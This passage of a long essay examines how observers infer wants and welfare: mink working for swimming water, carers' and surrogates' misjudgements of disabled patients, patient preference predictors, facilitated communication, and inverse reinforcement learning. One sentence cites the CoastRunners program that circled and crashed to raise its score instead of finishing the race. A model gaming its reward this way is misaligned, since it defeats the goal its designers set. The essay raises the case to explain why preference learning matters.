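Mason and colleagues then shut seven male and seven female mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent when they had no food and by 34 per cent when they could not reach the pool. It did not rise when they lost the second nest site or the empty compartment.

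The paper's claim that the responses to losing food and losing the pool were indistinguishable is doubtful. The manuscript gives a test statistic of t = 2.47 for the difference, which would normally be significant with 14 animals, so either the figure is a misprint or losing food had a bigger effect. Cortisol also rises with exertion, and the mink whose activity increased most when they lost the pool tended to have the largest rises. They may have been restless because they were frustrated, but cortisol alone can't establish that.

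Food was free in this experiment, so it didn't show how much weight the mink would push to reach it. The researchers then tested a second group of 16 mink, with food behind its own door and weights of up to 3 kg. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, gives the average maximum weights the mink pushed: 2,062 grams for food, 2,000 for the bath, 1,312 for tunnels and 1,281 for toys. An average male mink weighs about 1,800 grams and a female about 1,000.

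Comparing swimming water with food makes the result much easier to interpret, because food clearly matters to mink. But these mink could eat as much as they liked once through the door, so the comparison is with ordinary meals, not with rescue from starvation. The figures also don't show that a bath matters 1.6 times as much as a toy, because pushing twice the weight may take more or less than twice the effort, and a small female will find 2 kg harder to push than a large male will.

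### Whether mink miss water they have never had

All the mink in these experiments had used the pool before the researchers measured how much they wanted it. Most farmed mink never see one. In *To swim or not to swim*, Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008) concluded that swimming is probably an incentive that creates its own motivation rather than an innate need, so a mink would want swimming water only after trying it. Two fur-trade associations paid for the work behind this review, but it was not simply the industry's answer to its critics, since one of its authors, Jonathan Cooper, had also worked on the 2001 experiment.

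Vinke and colleagues point out that some mink never swim. In one study, 14 of 40 mink with access to a bath stayed out of it. They also suspect that shutting any door an animal is used to opening may be stressful, whatever is behind it. The 2001 experiment is partial evidence against this, because the same mink showed no rise in cortisol when they lost access to the second nest site or the empty compartment. But in a later experiment, Warburton and Mason found no significant hormone response when they blocked the bath, although the mink scrabbled to get in.

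Thirst is another possible explanation for the cortisol, since mink like to drink from open water. It does not explain why they want the bath, because they still worked for it when the researchers gave them a free drinking bowl.

Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris (2017), in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, reply that a mink may stay out of a bath because the bath is badly designed, because the mink fears new objects or because it met water too late in life. They describe an experiment in which 18 young mink with no experience of baths had access to one for ten days. All of them swam, and 12 swam on every day the researchers watched. When the same researchers tried this with adults, some never went in. This suggests that most mink are ready to swim if they get the chance early, but it does not show that they felt the lack of water beforehand.

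The sight or smell of the pool could also make mink want it. In *Is out of sight out of mind?* (2003), Warburton and Mason tested six mink twice, once with the resources close by and once with them screened and at a distance from where the mink chose between them. The mink valued food most both times, but they were less motivated to reach the toys when they could not see them. Maximum price was the only one of five measures that the screens did not affect. Vinke and colleagues read the results as tentative evidence that seeing water has little effect on how much mink want it. But these mink knew what was behind the screens, so the experiment could not test whether remembering the water made them want it.

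Patterson-Kane and colleagues report that hens, by contrast, do little work for dust-bathing litter unless they can see it while they work. A researcher who hides the litter and one who displays it could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much hens need it.

Another way to find out whether mink miss water is to compare mink that live with it and without it. Researchers usually record stereotypic behaviour, such as pacing the same route again and again, which is common in barren cages. The studies that Nielsen and colleagues review disagree:

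- Hansen and Jeppesen kept 80 mink all their lives in cages with a basin, which they filled for half of the animals and left empty for the rest. Stereotypic behaviour was equally common in both groups.
- Ahola and colleagues gave mink a pool from about ten weeks of age. These mink spent 10 per cent of their active time on stereotypic behaviour, compared with 29 per cent for mink without a pool.
- Vinke's group gave 28 mink water from six weeks of age and kept another 28 without it. They found no significant difference.

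A pool may do little for adult mink whose habits are already fixed. But that doesn't explain the negative results in the first and third studies, because those mink had swimming water before adulthood.

Taking water away seems to be worse than never providing it. Mink that grew up with a small water bowl and then lost it for four months showed more stereotypic behaviour and more signs of chewing their fur than mink that had never had one. So a farmer who tries pools and later removes them could leave the mink worse off than before.

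If Vinke and colleagues are right, farmed mink don't suffer from a longing for water, but they might still enjoy it and benefit from it if they had it. The evidence that mink must discover water before they want it bears mainly on whether a farm cage frustrates them, and less on whether a pool would improve their lives.

### Why mink want water

Mink that work hard to reach a pool do not necessarily swim in it much. In one study of young mink in enriched enclosures, females swam for about two minutes a day and males for less than one. In another, the number of swims in 24 hours ranged from 0 to 177. Much of the time, mink walk along the edge, look into the water or dip their heads in, as wild mink do when searching for prey. Mink used one set of pools far more when the water had partly frozen, and they dug at the ice.

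Nielsen and colleagues conclude that mink value water mostly as something to explore. A farmer who knew only that mink will work for access to swimming water might install a plain, deep tank and be disappointed. Mink can even treat water as an obstacle. When researchers flooded the middle of three connected cages, mink crossed it less often and scratched at the closed entrance to a dry tunnel. The review therefore recommends placing water where mink can walk around it.

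Hansen and Jensen tried to find out why mink want swimming water by making them press a lever to get two minutes with either a bath or a running wheel. The mink worked equally hard for both, and harder than for an empty box. When one required more presses, they did not use the other more, even if it required none. Exercise therefore cannot be the only reason they want water, because the wheel would then have been at least a partial substitute.

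### Objections to reading welfare from effort

As the weighted doors became heavier, mink visited less often but stayed longer and did more with the resource on each visit. Counting visits alone would therefore make demand look more sensitive to door weight than it is, so Hansen and Jensen fixed the length of each visit.

Fixing the length of each visit avoids this but may understate the value of anything that takes time to enjoy. Calves that could switch on a light kept it on for 74 per cent of the day, but earned much less light when each reward was short. No single design solves both problems, so a result is more convincing if it holds up under several. The finding that mink value water holds up better than water's exact rank, since the running wheel ranked equally high.

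A more basic objection is that animals do not always try to avoid work. Many will work for food while the same food is freely available, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. Franks (2019) argues in *What do animals want?* that animals value effort and learning for their own sake, contrary to the economic model, in which they try to avoid effort. If so, a mink may push open a light door partly because it enjoys pushing. But it could enjoy pushing any of the doors, including the one to the empty compartment, so this does not explain why the pool ranked first. The objection therefore casts more doubt on conclusions drawn from small efforts than on those drawn from large differences in effort.

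How hard mink work for water also measures how much they want it, which is not the same as how much they enjoy it. Mason and colleagues justified their method by saying that pleasure plays a central role in motivating choice. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, which drives an animal to seek a reward, from liking, which is the pleasure of having it. Vinke and colleagues apply his distinction to mink and suggest that once mink have experienced water, "they like it". However, most of their evidence shows that mink want water, because they work for it and react when they lose it.

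This matters especially if they are right that access to water creates the desire for it. Giving mink a pool might then resemble Parfit's addictive drug, which produces a craving and satisfies it without adding any pleasure. Animals play mainly when healthy and free from stress, so play is some evidence against this. In one study, young mink with a small water basin played about 29 per cent more than those without one. Some of the extra play was away from the water, so not all of it was use of the basin.

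Animals may also want things that harm them. Franks gives the example of dogs and chocolate, and describes experiments from the 1960s in which rats worked hard for opioids. Someone who relied on demand alone might have concluded that a good life for a rat includes drugs. When later experimenters housed rats with other rats in complex surroundings, they avoided the drug. The strong demand had depended on how the rats lived, so improving their housing was the better response.

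Animals may also fail to work for something that benefits them. In one study, sows did not work for rubber mats, although other research had found that the mats made pigs more comfortable. How hard an animal works for something is thus a poor guide to benefits that it cannot foresee or connect with the task. For swimming water, the obvious thing to check is the effect on health, and Nielsen and colleagues report that farmers can provide the water without directly harming the mink's health.

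### What the researcher never offers

Franks's main criticism is that every researcher selects the options before the animal makes any choice, based on a model of what animals could want and why. Anything left out effectively gets a value of zero until someone thinks of including it.

Farm research often starts from what a farm could install. Franks notes that researchers who take this approach don't test the most basic want, which is whether the animal would like to leave. The mink experiment has the same limit, because every option opened off a farm cage, while wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long. The mink made little effort to reach an empty compartment, which shows that they place little value on another bare box but doesn't show how much they would value a riverbank.

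The demand test may also miss the value of choice itself, because every animal in it is already learning, exploring and deciding what to work for. An experimenter can measure whether the animal wants more choices, but not what it gained by going from none to some, which could be a lot for an animal from a farm cage. Franks suggests testing such experiences by repeatedly giving an animal the experience in one place, then measuring whether it spends more time there when the experience is no longer available.

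Poor welfare can also distort the results of these tests. Pigs and horses normally like sugar water, but those in a bad state may not work for it. Weak demand can therefore mean that a resource is unimportant to an animal or that the animal is doing too badly to care, and animals doing that badly need help most. Franks raises a similar problem with differences between individuals. Some rats work much harder than others to keep their surroundings dark, which is safer for a rat. The rats' choices alone do not show whether a carer should accept that the others care less about safety or treat their lack of interest as a symptom and try to change it.

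People can also change what animals want. Breeders have selected docile animals for thousands of years, and Franks asks whether a pig would have good welfare if gene editing made it want to live in a narrow stall. A simple desire theory implies that it would. Anyone alarmed by that answer is relying on some other idea of what is good for a pig, and more preference tests will not show whether that idea is correct.

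Franks still supports testing what animals want. Without such tests, people would have only their own intuitions to go on, even for animals that live mainly by smell or hearing. She wants researchers to state their models openly so that others can see what is missing. Even this modest step would have helped readers of the mink study, who might otherwise take "most preferred" to mean preferred to everything.

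### When the indicators disagree

Because each kind of evidence has gaps, researchers combine demand tests with measures of health, behaviour and stress hormones. Some also test whether animals judge uncertain situations optimistically. They teach an animal that one signal means a reward and another means something unpleasant, then present a signal halfway between the two. If the animal responds as if a reward were coming, researchers take this optimism as a sign of good mood.

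In a related test, Vinke's group measured how strongly mink reacted to a signal that food was coming. Rats react more strongly to such a signal after stressful isolation and less strongly in enriched housing. Mink with and without swimming water reacted similarly, which counts against the idea that those without it are in a worse state. But each group had so few animals that the researchers could have missed a real difference.

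Welfare indicators sometimes disagree because they measure different things. Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021) found in *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced* that enriching the cages quickly made mink less eager to investigate whatever researchers presented, which they interpret as a fall in boredom. This eagerness was unrelated to stereotypic behaviour, so a mink that never paces may still be bored. Nielsen and colleagues accordingly treat stereotypic behaviour as a sign of poor welfare, but not its absence as proof of good welfare.

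Demand tests consistently find that mink value water, but studies of mink living without it have had inconsistent results. Kornum and colleagues argue that deciding which evidence to give more weight is partly a value judgement. A scientist who equates welfare with health and normal functioning will give more weight to the studies of mink without water, while one who cares most about feelings or natural behaviour may give more to the demand tests. Kornum and colleagues would give the mink the benefit of the doubt and provide water. That is reasonable if providing it unnecessarily would do the mink little harm and wrongly withholding it would do a lot, although farmers would pay for the water whether or not the mink needed it.

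The European review was written to advise the European Commission on whether to regulate fur farming more strictly or phase it out. Its experts started with a list of 33 welfare problems that animals can have. They estimated how severe each would be for mink, how long it would last and how often it would occur, then selected the five with the highest scores for closer study. This method puts very different problems, from bite wounds to boredom, on one scale. But the scores are human judgements, and there is no agreed way to convert a mink's effort to open a 2 kg door into a level of severity.

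Lack of open water contributes to four of the mink's five main problems, including restricted movement and too little to explore. Nielsen and colleagues concluded that farmers cannot prevent or substantially reduce these two problems in the cages they use now, and this conclusion does not depend on whether swimming is a true need. Extra space alone did little good in most experiments. In one, doubling the size of the cage did not reduce abnormal behaviour, but adding objects did. However, the things that mink use and work for take up room, and a standard cage is too small to hold a pool.

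## People with disabilities judged by carers, doctors and relatives

Carers, doctors and relatives can ask most disabled people about their lives, and often know them well, but they still misjudge what the person wants and how good the person's life is. These are errors of proxy judgement, which means one person's estimate of another person's wishes or quality of life. Researchers have to infer a mink's welfare from its behaviour and body, but they can measure how large these errors are because disabled people can answer questions or make choices of their own.

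### Quality of life from inside and outside

For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said that their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would consider their daily lives undesirable. Whether interviewees rated their lives as good or poor, they linked the rating to harmonious relationships and a balance between body, mind and spirit, which are harder for an outsider to notice than a wheelchair. But nearly half did not rate their quality of life as good or excellent, so the figure does not show that disability makes no difference.

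*Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) cites a comparison in which 86 per cent of people with high-level quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17 per cent of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought their own would be average or better after such an injury. Not Dead Yet, a disability group that opposes assisted suicide, compiled Gill's list and had a reason to pick striking figures, but selective quotation is unlikely to explain a gap of 69 percentage points. Emergency staff see patients in the first hours after an injury and may rarely see how they live five years later.

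Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem and leaves a person conscious but unable to speak or move, though many can still blink or look up and down. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) sent 168 members of a French patients' association a questionnaire asking them to rate their lives from −5 to +5, where +5 was the best period of their life before the stroke and −5 the worst period they had ever had.

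Of the 65 people whose answers were complete enough to use, 47 (72 per cent) gave a rating of 0 or higher, which Bruno and colleagues classed as happy. Zero is a generous cut-off, but the median in this group was +3, compared with −4 among the other 18. Only 21 per cent of respondents spent most of the day on activities they considered important, so outsiders would have been right about the restrictions, but many would have been wrong about how people felt under them.

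The 72 per cent figure is unreliable because 77 of the people invited did not reply and another 26 left out answers about their quality of life. Depending on how many of these 103 people were happy, the share of everyone invited who were happy could be anywhere from 28 to 89 per cent. The true figure is probably below 72 per cent, because the 26 who left out answers had more pain and less education than those included, and both tend to go with lower satisfaction. The respondents were also less disabled than the usual picture of the syndrome suggests, since about half had recovered some speech and 70 per cent had recovered some limb movement. Some may also have hesitated to say that they were miserable because a carer helped them fill in the form.

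People who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer were happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died earlier. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed the same 39 people in 2007 and 2013. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly three quarters reported a stable or better quality of life, and the degree of physical handicap in 2007 did not predict quality of life in 2013. This makes it less likely that early contentment soon wears off. But the results exclude people who died between the surveys, and some stable ratings may have been low throughout.

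The answers about death complicate the result. Only four of the 59 people who answered the question about euthanasia wanted it, but 58 per cent of respondents did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Even among those classed as happy, only half wanted resuscitation.

Bruno and colleagues conclude that doctors should tell newly locked-in patients that they have a good chance of becoming happy again. They also propose that a patient who asks to die should first have time to reach a steady state, which may take up to a year. BioEdge reports that the Oxford ethicist Julian Savulescu attacked their optimistic picture and objected to refusing death to depressed patients who want it. The proposed delay resembles Mill's example of stopping a man from crossing an unsafe bridge, since death is irreversible and patients may not know how they will feel later. But the delay could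 mean a year of great distress rather than a few lost minutes, and more than a quarter of respondents were still unhappy after at least a year with the syndrome.

Outsiders' guesses also affect how health services spend money. Health economists often value a condition by asking healthy people how many years of life they would give up to avoid it. Bruno and colleagues question these figures because healthy people may imagine life with the condition wrongly.

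### Relatives who predict treatment wishes

When a patient is unconscious or confused, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. The patient can't confirm the choice at the time, so researchers test how well surrogates do this with patients who can still answer. They describe hypothetical illnesses to the patients, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask the surrogates to predict the answers.

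In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies that compared patients' treatment preferences with their surrogates' predictions. The studies included 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 patients and their surrogates, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* More than 90 per cent of the 151 scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates predicted the patient's preference correctly 68 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 72). They did best when the scenario involved the patient's current health (79 per cent) and worse when it involved dementia (58 per cent), a condition in which patients often need someone else to decide.

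Guessing between yes and no would be right half the time, so 68 per cent is a modest improvement. It can also look better than it is when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study of 200 pairs, in which surrogates predicted with 96 per cent accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, and surrogates identified only one of the five who did not. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

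kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Surrogates also answered yes for 195 of the patients, so chance would produce agreement in about 95.1 per cent of pairs (0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025). Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. The surrogates knew what most people want after a stroke but knew very little about how their own relative's wishes differed.

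The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps families predict a patient's treatment choices. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* notes that, in the 2006 review, surrogates were not significantly more accurate if they had discussed treatment with the patient or if the patient had chosen them. *I Wish I Knew* adds that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, so talking may increase their confidence more than their accuracy. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies with better results. In one, prior discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy. In the other, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a member of the research team. A guided conversation about values may be more useful than a single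 conversation about ventilators.

Some surrogates choose what they think is best for the patient rather than trying to predict the patient's wishes. In one study, 78 per cent put more weight on the patient's wellbeing than on preferences. A daughter who overrides her father's wishes for his own good may already know what he would have said, and a better prediction would not change her decision.

Surrogates may also base their decisions on what they would want for themselves. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old and recommended what the surrogate should do. People who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it. Overall, 39.8 per cent supported the treatment if the patient had normal cognition, and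 21.5 per cent if the patient had dementia. Dementia lowered support by 18.6 percentage points even when the patient had left written instructions asking for the treatment. The experiment shows people setting aside a clear request because of what they assume about life with dementia. Families at a bedside may behave differently, because the respondents were members of the public judging a stranger in a short story that did not mention the chance of survival.

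Doctors' orders can also fail to reflect a patient's wishes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in the medical record agreed with what patients had said they wanted in only 30.2 per cent of cases. As with the salt tests in Kenya, someone already had the information, but it was not used in the decision.

### AI systems that predict a patient's wishes

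In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would use characteristics such as age, sex and religion to estimate what a patient wants. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007, well before researchers could build it with today's AI.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a working prototype that used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used more information about the person's own preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the person's partner did, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time.

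The comparison with partners is convincing because the model and the partners were predicting the same people's answers. The margin over the 68 per cent in the 2006 review means little, since the questions were different. At 70.6 per cent accuracy, the model would still be wrong about whether to restart the heart for about three in ten patients. A hospital should also compare any such model with the simplest rule, which is to assume that every patient wants what most people want.

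Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as their own writing. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the writing reveals what the patient wanted, the family can read it directly. If it doesn't, the model will produce a plausible answer based on what similar people want, and the family may mistake it for the patient's own view. The second half of this argument is stronger than the first, because a family may not have time to read 20 years of email, and software could still help by finding the relevant passages and showing them unaltered.

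Surrogates seem willing to use tools that predict a patient's preferences, as long as the surrogates keep control of the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many thought the surrogate, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide, and some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

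All these accuracy figures measure how well a surrogate or model predicts what a patient says now about an illness the patient may never have had. If healthy people misjudge life with paralysis, a perfectly accurate prediction would repeat the patient's misjudgement. The best available evidence about someone's wishes may therefore be a poor guide to how that person would fare.

### Carers' opinions and choice tests

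People with profound intellectual disabilities often cannot answer a questionnaire, and some have no words or signs, so carers have traditionally judged what they like. In 1988 Green and colleagues compared staff opinion with a systematic test of seven such people's preferences. They presented 12 items and recorded which ones each person approached. The results did not match staff opinion. In a second experiment, with five of the people, items that the test had identified as preferred usually worked as rewards in teaching. Items that staff had chosen worked only if the person had also approached them in the test.

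In *Integrating Caregiver Report With a Systematic Choice Assessment to Enhance Reinforcer Identification*, Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1996) studied six children and teenagers with severe or profound intellectual disabilities. Their carers, five mothers and one grandmother, knew them better than most staff do. Each carer ranked 16 standard items, including a mirror, coffee grounds, an ice pack and a hug, by how much she thought the child would like them. The researchers then gave each child a preference test like those given to hens. They offered every possible pair of items, 120 in all, and recorded which item the child reached for, looked at or moved towards.

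The correlation between the carers' rankings and the children's choices was only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. The carers then made their own lists of the children's favourite items, in as much detail as they liked (for example, smooth peanut butter on lightly toasted bread). When they ranked these items, the correlation rose to 0.32, which was significant but still weak.

However, the carers had suggested better items than the researchers. Fisher and colleagues took each child's top choice from each list and put the two items beside separate chairs or squares on the floor. The child could have an item by sitting or standing next to it. All five children tested this way mostly chose the item from the carer's list. So the mothers were good at naming things their children might enjoy, but poor at judging which of them the children liked best. The most effective method was to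 have the carer write the list and the child rank it.

Other studies have found carers more accurate. Newton, Ard and Horner (1993), in *Validating Predicted Activity Preferences of Individuals with Severe Disabilities*, asked 24 staff to rate activities for 14 people as "likes a lot", "likes" or "dislikes", and then let each person choose between pairs. The ratings predicted 78 per cent of the choices, and were more accurate when the two ratings were further apart. This fits the weak correlations in the 16-item study reasonably well, because telling a favourite from something the person dislikes is easier than ranking that many items.

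A written care plan can make an opinion about what someone likes look more certain than it is. In 1999 Reid and colleagues tested a sample of the preferences listed in the care plans of people with profound multiple disabilities. Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessment & Research* reports their finding that 33 per cent were strong preferences and 42 per cent moderate ones. The other quarter were neither, and two people often avoided some of the things their plans said they liked. Even people who can speak may not mention everything they like. *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* describes Dorothy, who, like her carers, named drawing as a favourite. When she could choose, puzzles were among her top choices, although nobody had mentioned them.

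These tests have the same limits as tests on animals. They record what a person wants for a few seconds on one day. Fisher and colleagues also left out anything that staff could not hand over quickly in a classroom, such as a pony ride, so their tests could not have shown that a child loved ponies.

### Facilitated communication

A helper who believes that a person is speaking for themselves may see no need to test whether they are. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand, arm or shoulder of someone who cannot speak while that person points to letters. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* recounts how Rosemary Crossley first used it in Australia with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. In the 1980s and 1990s it spread to people with autism and intellectual disabilities, and seemed to reveal unexpected abilities. One girl apparently asked, through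 a facilitator, to leave her institution and go to school, and a court allowed it. In the United States, some typed messages contained accusations of sexual abuse.

A tester can find out who is writing by asking a question that the facilitator cannot answer. In 1993 Wheeler and colleagues did this with 12 people at a centre in New York State. They showed each person a picture, sometimes showed the facilitator a different one, and asked the person to type what their own picture showed. Neither could see the other's picture. The pairs typed correct names only when both had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the typed word often named the facilitator's picture.

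In such tests, people typed the names of pictures that only the facilitator had seen, which shows that the facilitators were producing the words without knowing it. Defenders say that the tests make people anxious, or that autistic people may have trouble finding words. Either could explain wrong answers, but not answers that match the facilitator's picture. People can make small guiding movements without noticing, as players do with a Ouija board. One facilitator, Janyce Boynton, had typed accusations of abuse with a teenager in Maine and was convinced that they were the girl's own words. When a blinded test showed that the answers followed what Boynton had seen, she gave up the method and later campaigned against it.

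A later study, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, argues that the facilitator is not the only author, because facilitated texts show stylistic traces of both people. But the study also says that style cannot show who supplied the content. Someone may affect the rhythm or spelling of a message without having made the accusation in it, so the blinded test remains the better evidence. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* explains that facilitators were originally meant to withdraw their support as the person improved. This suggests another good check, because someone who types alone, with nobody prompting, leaves no doubt about who is writing.

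Doctors and relatives tend to underestimate how good a disabled person's life is. The facilitators made a different mistake by overestimating how much they knew about a disabled person's thoughts. They meant well, and the fluent messages seemed to constantly confirm their belief. Asking the person whether the method was working could not correct the mistake, because the facilitator would also have typed the answer.

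### Adaptive preferences

Most respondents with locked-in syndrome call themselves happy, but many outsiders suspect that they have only learned to expect less. Philosophers have made similar arguments about adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have. Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may come to want very little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are doing well. If disability has the same effect, satisfied disabled people may be worse off than they say.

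In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability does not by itself make a person worse off overall, though it can be bad in particular respects or in a hostile society. She accepts that some preferences are adaptive, meaning that people form them to fit limited options, but objects to how outsiders identify them. People also adapt to parenthood and to new countries, and others don't usually dismiss their contentment for that reason. An outsider who dismisses a disabled person's contentment as adaptation is therefore assuming that disability is bad, which is the claim in dispute. This reasoning lets outsiders reject any testimony they find surprising, so nothing a disabled person says could change their minds.

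Barnes is right that surprise is not evidence, and the locked-in survey supports her in one respect. Respondents were more likely to be unhappy if they were anxious, could not speak or were dissatisfied with how much they could get out. If people simply lowered their expectations until any life seemed fine, their ratings should depend little on such circumstances. The respondents had also all lived without the syndrome before their strokes, so they had known both conditions, unlike the monk who has only known the monastery and most of the outsiders who doubt them.

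Other evidence supports the sceptics. Bruno and colleagues suggest that happy respondents may have changed their needs and values, while unhappy ones could not give up the ones they had before. The number of happy respondents who did not want resuscitation also raises doubts about what a positive rating means. But someone can enjoy life and still refuse a violent procedure that might leave them worse off, so these answers don't show that the ratings were false.

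The dispute arises partly because "adaptation" covers several different changes. A woman may feel as bad as ever but give a higher rating because she now compares herself with other patients. In that case the sceptic is right that her rating is misleading. But if her grief has passed and she feels better, a hedonist would say that her wellbeing has improved. Most desire theorists would agree if she has come to care most about talking with her children and can do so. In these last two cases her report is accurate, so someone who thinks she is still missing something important needs to defend a list of things that are good for everyone.

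Researchers can test for a change in how people use the scale. Bruno and colleagues tried to prevent it by tying the top of the scale to the best period of each person's own life, although memories of that period may change too. Researchers can also ask people about their mood at random moments, which doesn't require them to judge their life as a whole. In 2005 Riis and colleagues did this for a week with 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, but healthy people expected the patients' moods to be much worse. The study looked at dialysis rather than paralysis, but it shows that outsiders can make large errors even when the questions leave patients little room for lowered standards.

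Barnes's argument also does not show how to interpret missing testimony. Taking disabled people's word seriously includes believing the 18 who said they were unhappy, but it does not justify guessing what the 103 without usable answers would have said. The argument does not help with facilitated communication either, because sympathetic listeners believed the messages without checking who had composed them.

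Studies would provide better evidence if they followed people from soon after their injury, asked about their mood repeatedly, and kept track of those who died or stopped answering. Carers can also try a test more like Dawkins's experiment, in which caged hens changed their choice after a few minutes in an outdoor run. Suppose a man says he is content to stay indoors, and his carers offer him regular trips out. If he goes every week and complains when a trip is cancelled, his earlier contentment probably reflected a lack of options. If he tries the trips for a while and prefers his old routine, his carers have good reason to believe him. They should be ready to continue the trips, since the mink that lost their water did worse than those that had never had any.

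## Machines that infer what people want from what they do

A carer who offers a man regular trips out, and watches whether he keeps going on them, is working out what he wants from what he does. Computer scientists have tried to make machines do the same. Their main method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers an agent's goals from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a goal and the machine learns how to achieve it.

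One reason to infer what people want from what they do is that goals written by hand tend to leave something out. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program rewarded for its score never finished the course, because it could score higher by driving in circles, crashing as it went.

### From behaviour to a goal

The method describes a person's situation in four parts:

- The states are the situations the person can be in.
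- The actions are what the person can do in each state.
- The dynamics are the chances that an action in one state leads to each possible next state.
- The reward function gives each action in each state a number for how good it is for the person.

The observer knows the first three parts but not the fourth. By watching, the observer also learns the person's policy, the rule for what the person does in each state. A computer then searches for a reward function that would make this policy sensible.

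A retired man walks on dry days and stays in on wet ones. The computer might first try a reward of 1 for any walk and 0 for staying in. This guess does not fit, because a sensible man with those rewards would walk in the rain too. A reward of 1 for a dry walk, 1 for staying in on a wet day and 0 for anything else does fit.

Many other reward functions also fit the behaviour. If every reward is zero, for example, all behaviours are equally sensible. Early algorithms dealt with this by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward does not change which action is best. More observation can remove some of the rest. If the man starts walking on wet days after someone gives him an umbrella, he probably minded getting wet, not the grey sky.

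### The Boltzmann model

People do not always choose the best option, so most researchers now assume that they choose better options more often. This is the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality. For two options, A and B, it gives:

P(A) = exp(β × U(A)) ÷ [exp(β × U(A)) + exp(β × U(B))]

U is how much an option is worth to the person, and β is how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they almost never make a mistake.

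Suppose β is 1, a walk is worth 2 to the man and staying in is worth 1. He walks with probability 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. If the walk is worth 4, the figure rises to 95 per cent.

The computer uses the formula backwards, to infer the man's preferences from his choices. Suppose it starts by assuming he is equally likely to prefer walking by one unit or staying in by one unit. Each walk is 2.7 times as likely if he prefers walking as if he prefers staying in. The probability that he prefers walking is therefore 73 per cent after one walk, 95 per cent after three, and more than 99.99 per cent after ten.

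This works well for occasional slips, but badly for a mistake that someone makes again and again. If a man wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every evening, ten evenings will make the computer more than 99.99 per cent certain that he prefers to smoke. The model treats errors as random, so it reads a regular error as a strong preference, and more evidence only makes the wrong answer more certain. (The demand tests on mink have a similar weakness, because they treat effort as a measure of what an animal wants.)

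### Three men who behave alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from his mistakes, so the computer cannot solve the problem by learning both together from what the man does. They call whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour the "planner", which includes the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only what the planner and the reward function (the person's goals) produce together, and different pairs can produce the same behaviour, just as 3 × 4 and −3 × −4 both equal 12.

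Three different men could all walk on dry days and stay in on wet ones:

| | His rewards | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational man | 1 for a dry walk or a wet day indoors, 0 otherwise | Always picks the highest reward |
| Perfectly mistaken man | −1 for a dry walk or a wet day indoors, 0 otherwise | Always picks the lowest reward |
| Man of habit | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed rule and wants nothing |

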